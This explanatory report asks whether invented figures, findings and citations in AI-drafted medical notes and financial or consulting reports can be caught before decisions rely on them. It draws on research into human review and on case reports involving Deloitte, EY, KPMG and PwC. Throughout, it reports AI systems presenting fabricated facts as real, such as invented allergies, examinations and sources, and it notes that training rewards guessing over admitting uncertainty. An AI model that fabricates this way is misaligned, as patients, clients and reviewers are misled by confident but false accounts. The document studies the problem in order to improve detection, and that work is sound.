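# Can invented data in AI-written financial and medical summaries be caught before it influences decisions?

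## What invented data looks like and where it can be caught

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of existing text. Hospitals, brokers, banks and consulting firms now use these models to write summaries, such as medical consultation notes, hospital discharge letters, digests of annual reports and literature reviews for consulting studies. These summaries sometimes contain invented details, such as an allergy that nobody mentioned during the consultation or a citation to a study that doesn't exist.

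A fabrication is a figure, event, finding or study in a summary that does not exist in the source document or in the world. The source document is the record, transcript, filing or table that the summary should represent. Researchers usually write "hallucination" instead, but they disagree on what the word covers. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and found that some authors meant invented content, while others included factual errors, bad reasoning or false citations. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, defines the term in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) to include any inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, which would cover a misread number.

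### How a model writes a number that no source contains

To produce a summary, the model receives an instruction and the source document as one text. It calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the process. The source document shifts these probabilities towards its own contents, often strongly, but the basic process has no step that looks up a figure and copies it. In almost any financial text, an amount of money is likely to follow the words "operating cash flow was", and it can remain likely even when the source gives no amount.

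Li and Liu (2026) describe an extreme case in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. They trained a small open model further on text in the style of financial reports, then asked for summaries of passages that contained no absolute amounts. The original model invented a currency amount in 0.8% of cases, and the retrained versions did so in 90 to 100%. The same few amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred in summaries of unrelated passages, and individual phrases of this kind appeared in as many as half of the outputs. Li and Liu call this template injection. Their model is far too small to show how often a leading commercial product invents a figure, but the result helps explain why invented figures look right, since they are the kind of figure such sentences usually contain. A reviewer who sees only one summary could not notice the repetition.

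Citations go wrong for a related reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that models will produce errors even if their training text contains none. The proof considers using a model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. The rate at which the model writes invalid statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which this sorting goes wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, good sorting is impossible unless the fact itself appeared often enough in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays there appear exactly once, a model that has completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A journal reference is a similar kind of fact. Its form is very regular but its contents are close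 to arbitrary, so a model can learn the form perfectly and still have to guess the contents. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral thesis, they got three different titles, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later stages of training, which could teach a model to leave a gap, tend to teach it to guess instead, because most standard tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds a second pressure from this stage, human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. It also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. That covers far more than discharge letters, and the proof gives no rate for any particular product, but it is still a reason not to rely on prevention alone.

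### Four kinds of error

Many of the medical examples here come from ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none involving real patients, through three commercial scribes and checked the notes against the transcripts.

In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed this fabricated entry might withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) describes the financial equivalent, an answer that includes an acquisition found nowhere in the evidence.

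A misread item is real but ends up in the wrong place, such as the right number for the wrong year or the right diagnosis for the wrong person. In one case, the transcript recorded a cancer in the patient's maternal grandmother, but the scribe attributed it to the mother. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) identifies the wrong reporting period as a typical error in answers about company filings. An answer can also drop the magnitude, turning "$150 million" in a table into "$150".

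An unsupported inference starts from real material but goes further than the material allows. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives the example of a note that assumes a diagnosis the doctor was still evaluating. In a financial example from *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid a number in a company's annual report and asked models to recover it from the rest of the report. A fund had acquired 90% of a venture, and the venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. Two leading models of the time answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the price. The fund had put in $20.2 million, because a mortgage, detailed in a table, paid for most of the building.

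An omission is something important in the source that the summary leaves out, and it should be counted separately from fabrication. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note contained a new prescription and no allergy status. In a financial summary, dropping the single word "may" can make a company's forecast read like a promise. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes dropped qualifiers among its ten types of error in financial summaries.

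The boundaries between these types are unclear. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* gives the example of an answer that puts revenue at $94.2 billion when the filing gives $81.8 billion, and classifies it as a "wrong number" rather than a fabrication. But the model misread the filing only if $94.2 billion was another year's revenue. If the figure appears nowhere, the model made it up. Similarly, when a scribe records a heart tracing as done because a clinician mentioned planning one, the note turns a real remark into an event that didn't happen.

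Research teams also classify errors differently. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, divide hallucinations in clinical notes into fabrications, reversals of a fact, causes that nobody gave, and mixtures of unrelated topics. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026), a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, uses a single class, "unsupported assertion", that would include fabrications and many inferences. Two teams could therefore agree about every sentence in a note and still report different numbers of fabrications.

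### Comparison with the source, and outside lookup

Most of these errors show up when someone compares the whole summary with its source document. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors do this for every note. The doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence in the note, and whether each sentence in the transcript appeared in the note. Only the second check finds omissions, and it is much longer because the average transcript had about 110 sentences and the average note about 29. A clinician who only reads the draft does neither check and relies on memory.

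In finance, a correct figure can be missing from the source. A growth rate may be calculated from figures for two different years, and a margin from two different lines of the accounts, so searching the filing for "11%" may not be enough to check it, and the reviewer has to redo the calculation. Li and Liu rank invented quantities by how hard they are to spot. An amount with a currency sign is easy because simple pattern-matching software can find it. A bare "growth of 11%" is harder and needs to be checked against the source. A phrase like "maintained stable debt levels" is the hardest because it makes a claim about quantity without containing a number.

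Comparing a summary with its source can show that a statement is unsupported, but an unsupported statement may still be true. If a recording is inaudible, for example, someone has to ask the patient or check older records to find out whether the patient is allergic to aspirin.

Other errors require a check outside the source from the start. Researchers call errors that conflict with the wider world extrinsic, and those that conflict with the supplied text intrinsic. To check a cited study, the reviewer has to find the article, compare the bibliographic details, and read enough to see whether it supports the claim, because, as Heydari and Alavi note, models produce both invented references with convincing details and real references that are irrelevant. A reviewer who stops after finding the article can miss invented details. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*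 (2026), experts assessed a system's answers to scholarly questions, and the system frequently attached made-up identifiers, journal names or authors to otherwise valid references. The experts rarely noticed, and one did so by chance because the mistake was in that expert's own name. The reviewer also has to check the regulations to catch an invented regulatory requirement, another of Chen and colleagues' examples.

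### From draft to decision

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes products that record a medical conversation, transcribe it and generate a summary from the transcript, often using a template. Some also write referral letters, add clinical codes or fill in parts of the health record. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve the output before any further action. It lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would, among the risks. After the clinician signs the note, it passes to later readers, such as a specialist, a pharmacist or the same clinician six months later, and one of them decides on treatment.

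Unlike most later readers, the person who signs a consultation note was present at the consultation. Two of the three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said that an examination was not possible, but the note still contained an examination section describing the rash. That clinician is well placed to spot the error, while a colleague who reads the record later has no reason to doubt it unless something else in the note shows that the consultation was by phone. Signing is therefore often the last point at which someone with independent knowledge of the consultation checks the note.

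Invented data is harder to catch in discharge summaries because they draw on a whole chart, and the doctor who signs the summary is unlikely to have witnessed everything in it. In the study of newborns, the chart included investigations, medication logs, nutrition records, nursing documentation and daily progress notes.

Checking a summary later also depends on someone having kept the source. Once the audio and transcript of a consultation are gone, the note is the only record of what was said. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long both remain available.

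In finance and consulting, an analyst or consultant drafts a document with a model's help, a colleague or supervisor reviews it, the firm publishes it or sends it to a client, and the client or an investor acts on it. FINRA reports that its member firms use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them, and warns that inaccurate client or market data can affect decisions. Its rules require every firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, but the report lists human review of model outputs among the practices that firms "may want to consider".

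Later readers can sometimes check a financial summary more easily than a medical one. A listed company's annual report is public, so any investor with the time can compare a summary against it. Readers can't do the same for a consultant's report based on interviews or a client's private data. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an undetected error can pass into automated reporting systems or investment algorithms, in which case the internal review was the only human check.

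### Points of discovery

The point of discovery is the stage at which somebody finds a fabrication, which can be before sign-off, between sign-off and use, or after use. Sign-off means the clinician's signature or, in a firm, approval to release a document. Use means making a decision that relies on the fabricated item, so reading it does not count.

| Point of discovery | Medical example | Financial or consulting example |
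|---|---|---|
| Before sign-off | The clinician deletes a false allergy from the draft | A reviewer cannot find a cited study and removes it |
| After sign-off, before use | A pharmacist queries the allergy before anyone changes the treatment | A reader of the published report finds the false citation before anyone acts on it |
| After a decision has relied on it | A doctor has already withheld the drug | An investor has already traded, or the client has already changed a policy |

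Invented data is caught in time if it is discovered at either of the first two points and the correction reaches everyone who would otherwise act on it. If a hospital corrects its own record but the family doctor still has the old letter, the error can still influence a decision. A correction after publication is too late if even one reader has already acted on the false item, however prompt the correction was and even if the action did no harm.

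This is a stricter and more factual standard than the severity grades common in research. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. A reviewer can assign that grade by judging what might follow, without knowing what became of the note. The point of discovery depends on what people did, which is often hard to establish from outside. When a firm withdraws a report and nobody knows whether a client had acted on it, we know the error was found after sign-off but not whether it was found in time. Fabrications that nobody finds have no point of discovery and won't appear in any case report.

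## What theory predicts about human review

How many fabrications get past sign-off depends on the number of summaries, the share of them that are faulty and the skill of the reviewer. With N summaries, a share p that contain a fabrication, and a detection rate d, the number that escape is

N × p × (1 − d)

Naito (2026) uses the same formula in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical study of institutions whose reviewers face a growing volume of AI-assisted documents. The formula is simplest when each faulty summary contains one fabrication and the reviewer deletes every fabrication they find.

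### A worked example

The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative. Suppose a hospital's software drafts 10,000 notes and p, the share containing fabrications, is 5%, so 500 notes are faulty. A reviewer who catches one third of the faulty notes removes about 167 and misses about 333.

A second reviewer of the same skill, working independently, catches a third of those 333 fabrications and leaves about 222. Independence means that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. This assumption is optimistic, because some fabrications are harder to spot than others. An invented blood pressure within the normal range, for example, will look fine to both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the easier half of the fabrications and about 7% of the harder half. Each still catches a third overall, but about 258 fabrications get past both.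 If the second reviewer overlooks almost exactly the same errors as the first, nearly 333 remain.

The hospital also sees only the 167 errors that its reviewer caught. Naito notes that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which number N × p × d, while the number that escape can grow unnoticed. A count of 167 could come from 500 faulty notes and a reviewer who catches about a third of them, or from 167 faulty notes and a reviewer who catches them all. If the count falls to 80 the next year, the software may have improved or the reviewer may be checking less carefully. To tell which, managers need to know how many errors there were to find, which is the reason for using seeded errors.

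### Why flags lose credibility as models improve

Suppose an automated checker is added that flags 90% of the faulty notes and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. The table shows the results for the original model and for one that fabricates a tenth as often.

| Illustrative figures for 10,000 notes | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes | 500 | 50 |
| True flags | 450 | 45 |
| False flags | 475 | about 498 |
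| Share of flags that are right | about 49% | about 8% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. Its false flags come from correct notes, and a better model writes slightly more of those, so the number of false flags hardly changes while the number of true flags falls by 90%. A reviewer who used to find a real error behind every second flag now has to open about twelve flags to find one. For half the flags to be real errors again, the checker's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

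The rate of false flags also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. The notes that Asgari and colleagues checked averaged about 29 sentences. If a checker had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct sentence, about 77% of fully correct notes of that length would have at least one false flag.

Low credibility does no harm if reviewers still open every flag. With p at 0.5%, a reviewer who does so and judges each one correctly leaves only the 5 fabrications that the checker missed. If false alarms lead the reviewer to open only half of the flags, about 28 fabrications remain.

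*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted to warn of sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were right, and it missed two thirds of the episodes. Sánchez adds that nobody had recognised how badly it performed in routine use, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. The program predicts illness and doesn't check text, but the same arithmetic applies to alerts about invented data.

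### When checking pays

Checking a summary pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the reviewer's time. If L is the average loss from a fabrication that escapes and c is the cost of one review, the condition is

p × d × L > c

With p at 5% and d at one third, a reviewer removes a fabrication from one note in 60. If each review costs $5 of a clinician's time, review pays only if an escaped fabrication costs more than $300 on average. With p at 0.5%, the threshold rises to $3,000. A false drug allergy could easily cost more than that, but a wrong date for a routine phone call almost never would. As models improve, it therefore makes more sense to check a few dangerous items thoroughly than to read everything lightly. L should exclude losses that a later check would have prevented.

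The condition adds up the time spent on review and the losses from errors regardless of who bears them, but the reviewer gives up the time while the patient or client suffers most of the loss. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) borrows a framework from behavioural economics in which people weigh, often subconsciously, the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain. On this account, showing a reviewer an explanation of the AI's answer helps only if checking with it takes less effort than working without it. A link from each sentence of a note to the matching line of the transcript might do that, but a paragraph of reasoning that takes as long to check as the note itself probably wouldn't.

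Paying people for accuracy is an expensive solution. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into checking AI output, where each additional unit of effort improves detection by less. It proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping the worker's effort above zero grows without limit as the AI improves. In an illustrative case where checking changes the outcome in one note out of 60, a worker whose effort costs $5 needs a bonus of $300 per accurate note to make checking worthwhile. The employer has to pay that bonus on about 97% of notes, most of which were correct before the check. If the AI made errors in only 0.5% of notes, the bonus would be $3,000.

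Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call an earlier version of this result the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it for managers. An employer could instead fine reviewers for each error they miss, but a fine works only if someone later finds the error.

Time is also limited. Checking 10,000 notes for three minutes each takes 500 hours. If the staff have only 250 hours, and they check half the notes properly and sign the rest unread, d falls from one third to one sixth and about 417 fabrications escape. Limited time is central to Naito's argument, and he cites evidence from patent offices. Examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

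Naito also claims that the load eventually outgrows any realistic amount of hiring, but this applies where anyone can submit documents. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls the caseload. This exclusion probably extends to consultation notes, since there can be no more notes than consultations. Nothing similar limits the number of reports a bank or consulting firm can draft.

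### Why reviewers miss errors

So far d has been a fixed number. Psychologists have spent decades studying people who monitor machines or search for rare things, and much of their work suggests that d falls when the machine is reliable and errors are scarce. Almost none of these studies used written summaries, so they give us reason to expect low detection rates but no way to estimate them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which a person must notice a cue and then decide what it means. A clinician can fail at either step, by skimming past an invented allergy or by noticing it and assuming the patient mentioned it while the clinician was typing. Researchers therefore distinguish sensitivity, the ability to tell an error from a correct item, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting an error.

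Automation bias, as first studied in aviation, means following wrong advice from a machine or overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention plays a central role in each. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in a clinic. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. If that holds for summaries, telling clinicians to read drafts carefully will achieve little by itself, and adding a second reviewer may help less than the formula for independent reviewers implies.

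AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, applies these ideas to AI drafts. It calls the clinician the "final filter" but notes that hospitals introduce the tools to save effort, and clinicians may save it by reviewing less carefully. Reviewers may not notice that they are doing so. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people on programming tasks, participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects in an AI agent's work.

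In studies from 1948 onwards, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch or listen for brief, occasional signals over long periods. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews these studies and the 75 years of research that followed. Participants detected fewer signals as time went on, and the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

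Vigilance decrement is the weakest of the analogies for a doctor who signs one note after each appointment. Mackworth's signals disappeared if missed, but a false sentence stays on the page, where the doctor can reread it. The analogy better fits someone working through a long queue of drafts, such as a doctor clearing a day's notes in the evening. AHRQ applies the term more loosely to clinicians who relax over weeks or months because the model rarely makes a mistake, which is closer to complacency.

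Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people search much less accurately when their target seldom appears. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes one such experiment, in which members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when 2% did. The effect seems to be even stronger for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

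The best evidence from professionals comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 images in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so at least those seven were visible.

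Rarity wasn't the only difference between the two readings, because the radiologists also knew that the second was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful. They also suggest routinely inserting known cases as an audit, which would let a hospital estimate d, something it can't do from its own error counts.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, since most of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. Reviewers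 of summaries seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias.

Some experiments found that rarity had little or no effect on how often people missed targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that misses are easy to reduce when people can correct their responses. Clinicians can usually make such corrections before signing a draft. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was relatively easy.

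The cause is also in dispute, and the remedy depends on it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate warn that someone whose attention lapses will report fewer real targets and fewer false ones, which in the data can look much like a change of criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. If attention is the problem, shorter sessions and breaks should help. If people have come to expect no errors, they need to see more of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to cure the effect, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also increased false alarms.

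These effects make d fall as p falls, but they can't cancel out a large improvement in the model. When p is 5%, reviewers who catch a third of the errors let through 333 fabrications in 10,000 notes. If p drops to 0.5%, only 50 notes are faulty, so even a reviewer who catches nothing lets through 50. But after a small improvement, more fabrications can get through than before. If p falls only to 4% and reassured reviewers catch just a tenth of the errors, they let through 360. Naito argues that growth in volume can have the same result. If the original error rate halves but the number of notes triples, reviewers who still catch a third of the errors let through 500.

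### What an expert can catch without the source

A good argument against this pessimism is that a reviewer who already knows the case can catch some errors without opening the source. This applies to analysts as well as to the clinician on a telephone call. An analyst who has followed a company for ten years will notice a revenue figure that is ten times too large.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) says that readers automatically test every message against what they already know while judging whether its source seems trustworthy. The psychologist Hugo Mercier has argued that these checks make people hard to deceive. The paper accepts this for human speakers, who risk their reputations when they sound sure of something false, but says that a language model sounds fluent and confident without that risk. Reviewers are left with the test against prior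 knowledge, which works only for facts they already know.

The benefit therefore depends on how many of the fabrications contradict something the reviewer knows. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the fabrications that contradict their own knowledge and 10% of the others. A clinician whose knowledge contradicts half of the fabrications in a note would catch 45% of them. A colleague who never met the patient, and whose knowledge contradicts only a tenth, would catch 17%, even if they read the note with the same care. The argument is strongest for gross errors and weakest for plausible ones, such as the invented amounts in Li and Liu's experiment. For example, an analyst who remembers that growth was "around 10%" won't question an invented 11%.

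An AI draft can also sway an expert's judgment. Sánchez proposes that clinicians do best when they form their own view before consulting the system and verify any disagreement. He calls this calibrated reliance, but presents it as a concept and has not measured it. In one mammography experiment he reviews, wrong suggestions from a simulated AI cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, but the radiologists could see the images, so even expertise combined with access to the source gave only partial protection.

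AHRQ adds that people tend to check a statement less closely when it agrees with what they already suspect, so a doctor's knowledge can make an invented finding harder to catch if it fits the expected diagnosis. It also warns that clinicians may remember less about a patient when software writes the note, because people retain information better when they produce it themselves. A doctor who signs the day's notes in the evening would then have less independent knowledge to check them against than one who wrote them.

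## Case reports from finance and the large accounting firms

A reader caught the best-documented invented citation in a consulting firm's work because he knew the supposed author. In August 2025 Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found a citation in a government review by Deloitte to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. The title was outside her field, and he had never heard of the book. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Rudge knew at once that the book was either "the world's best kept secret" or invented by AI.

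Between August 2025 and July 2026, outsiders found invented material in work published by each of the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The work consisted of consulting and marketing documents, not audited accounts, so these cases are not evidence that AI has put invented figures into audits.

### Deloitte's review of the Australian welfare system

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for A$440,000, to examine the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department has since released much of its correspondence with the firm, so we can follow the errors through each check.

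The final report cited two books by Crawford and a paper by another academic, Carolyn Adams, none of which exist. It gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title. It also quoted a judge on who has to prove that a welfare debt is owed, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on an earlier automated debt scheme. For the quotation, Deloitte cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, which has no such paragraphs.

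In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that its staff had used generative AI at the end of the project, for what it called publishing tasks. They gave the software a list of sources and some draft citations and asked it to complete the citations in the right style. They also asked it to shorten an existing summary of the Amato case. The staff had the source material for both tasks, and Deloitte had trained them to compare AI output with its sources. Deloitte wrote that they reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others, but it did not say how many they corrected or missed.

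Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of a review under the firm's policies. If staff did the required review and missed the errors, the case is evidence that such reviews catch few of the errors. If they skipped it, the case shows only that firms don't always follow their own rules.

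Three days before Deloitte delivered the report, a client official emailed the firm a list of "formatting issues" that included nine broken links in the footnotes. Someone had evidently tested the links, but that check would not have caught the invented books or the Adams paper, because those citations had no links.

The department's files also contain a later check of each reference, in which the checker marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Many of the problems were small, such as a wrong year, but the checker wrote in several notes that the cited work could not be found at all. The check required no expertise in welfare law, and either Deloitte or the department could have done it before delivery. But Deloitte had cited one ombudsman's report five times with the wrong report number, and the checker flagged the mistake only three times.

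Deloitte delivered the final report on 4 July 2025. The department published it on 14 August, according to a statement carried by the news site Region, and a journalist from The Australian Financial Review raised the false references with the department and the firm on 22 August. They were therefore discovered after sign-off, but it is harder to say whether they were discovered before the report was used. In an internal minute of 21 July, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1*, officials wrote that a taskforce was already consolidating the recommendations of Deloitte's review and other inquiries. The decisions that mattered most to welfare recipients, to stop cancelling and reducing payments, were made between July 2024 and March 2025, before Deloitte had finished. Nobody has shown that a decision relied on one of the invented sources,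 but the department had worked from the report for weeks before learning of them.

The full extent of the errors emerged slowly. On 22 August Deloitte told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the same journalist asked about the court quotation, which was in the body of the text. In September the department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, which it did. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole document, and the firm supplied a corrected version on 26 September. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records that the department replaced that version too, on 3 February 2026, to make further corrections, which the page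 does not describe.

### Marketing reports from EY, KPMG and PwC

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, found the next three cases. Its automated search collects public reports by large consulting firms and scans their references, and its staff then check the results by hand.

The first was a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, which EY Canada published in late 2025 to market its cybersecurity services. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, from May 2026, reports that more than half of the titles in the list of sources matched no real publication and that almost all of the web addresses were broken or fake. EY's executive summary valued all loyalty points worldwide at $200 billion and said that customers leave 30 to 50% of them unused. Six pages later, the report gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which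 would make the whole market worth at least $400 billion. EY cited a Forbes article for one version and a McKinsey report for the other, but neither source exists.

A reviewer could have caught that contradiction without opening any sources. The McKinsey reference would have been harder to catch because it had appeared word for word in a financial technology blog six months earlier, and EY or its software may have copied someone else's fabrication. Checking the draft against the blog would have seemed to confirm the reference. Only a search for the McKinsey report itself would have shown that the reference was fabricated.

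EY has not described what review the report had before publication. It took the report down after GPTZero's article. According to The Indian Express, EY told journalists that it was examining how the publication had come about and that the study was not connected to any client's project. By then, more than 60 Australian newspapers had carried a Canberra Times article that mentioned the report. There is no public record of a company changing its fraud controls because of the report, but such a change probably wouldn't be made public.

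KPMG's October 2025 report, *Total Experience*, described how organisations around the world use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its case studies covered the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* states that all four disputed what KPMG had written about them, and that the Financial Times verified the findings of GPTZero, an AI-detection company. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, eight months after publication.

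Most of the sources behind these case studies were real. KPMG cited an existing article about UBS, but the article does not describe AI agents. It also cited a Japanese railway company's press release as evidence that the company used AI agents to predict disruption, but the release dates from 2019 and does not mention AI. GPTZero's second *Chasing the Hallucinations* article rates only five of the 45 citations as accurate. It classes 28 as altered versions of real references and 12 as too vague to trace.

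GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported what KPMG had written. Twelve did, seven did in part, and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurately cited sources fully supported KPMG's claim, while 11 sources cited with a garbled title or author did. Software that only checks whether a reference exists would have passed four footnotes whose sources did not fully support the claim and rejected 11 whose sources did.

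GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations before publication, but it has no inside knowledge. Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had already covered the report. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* points out that organisations often cite such reports to justify positions they have already taken. The false case studies could therefore have helped a manager argue for buying AI agents, though no one has named a decision based on them.

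The PwC case, in July 2026, involved four reports that PwC Middle East had published since 2024. GPTZero's third *Chasing the Hallucinations* article identifies four invented citations across them, far fewer than in the EY report, but some of the claims in the text were more serious. PwC wrote that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using "Citizen Pulse", its system for analysing feedback from citizens. None of the sources it cited mention the system. PwC's Australian firm had run surveys under that name, so probably only the governments' use of it was invented. Another report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but its source gave 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks the larger number is a count of cars, which would make it a misreading rather than a fabrication.

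One web address in the references contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. Anyone reading the list closely could have noticed the tag, which should have prompted a check of the other references. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, PwC said that it has quality controls for its research and that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes in *В отчетах аудиторской фирмы PwC обнаружили сфабрикованные ИИ данные* that PwC did not explain how the errors had reached the final versions. The oldest of the four reports had been public for well over a year, and it is unknown what its readers did with it.

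### GPTZero's commercial interest

Each of the three investigations ends with an invitation to try GPTZero's citation checker, so the company profits if readers conclude that invented citations are widespread and that people can't find them unaided. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that the checker, which searches the web and academic databases for each cited work, is more than 99% accurate. In the KPMG article, GPTZero says that the checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but has a higher false alarm rate because it flags anything it can't verify online. GPTZero doesn't give that rate. The checker flagged most of KPMG's 45 citations, and GPTZero's staff, using a stricter definition, called 16 of them hallucinations.

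The company also ran its AI-text detector on the reports. The detector estimated an 84% chance that AI wrote the entire PwC report on Citizen Pulse. The estimate is much weaker evidence, because readers cannot check it and such detectors have a history of mislabeling human writing as AI-written.

The evidence about sources is better. GPTZero lists the disputed citations with its reasons, so anyone can check them. The Financial Times checked the findings on KPMG and, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*, those on PwC too. EY and KPMG withdrew their reports, which they probably would not have done if the findings were wrong. GPTZero's own interest therefore casts more doubt on how common such errors are than on whether these particular ones are real. It benefits from publicising a famous firm's bad report but not a clean one, and when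 it announced its automated search it did not say how many reports had passed.

### Whether the findings were unaffected

Deloitte insisted that its corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations of the welfare review, and this claim has some support. Much of the work was comparing computer code with legislation and policy, and citing invented law books would not change what the code does. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the same system separately, had drafted a report with similar themes, including poor alignment with the law and weak assurance. The department noted the overlap in a July minute, a month before anyone raised the false references.

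But Deloitte was judging its own work, and some of the errors were more relevant to its argument than it acknowledged. One was in the summary of the Amato case, which was legal content in a review of whether a system was lawful. Deloitte also cited Carney's article to support its recommendation for redesigning the system, but the journalist said in the enquiry that Carney argues there against the kind of design Deloitte wanted. Deloitte called this objection "misguided" because it believed Carney was criticising rigid systems, while it was recommending a flexible one. The article is real, but correcting its title does not settle whether it supports the recommendation.

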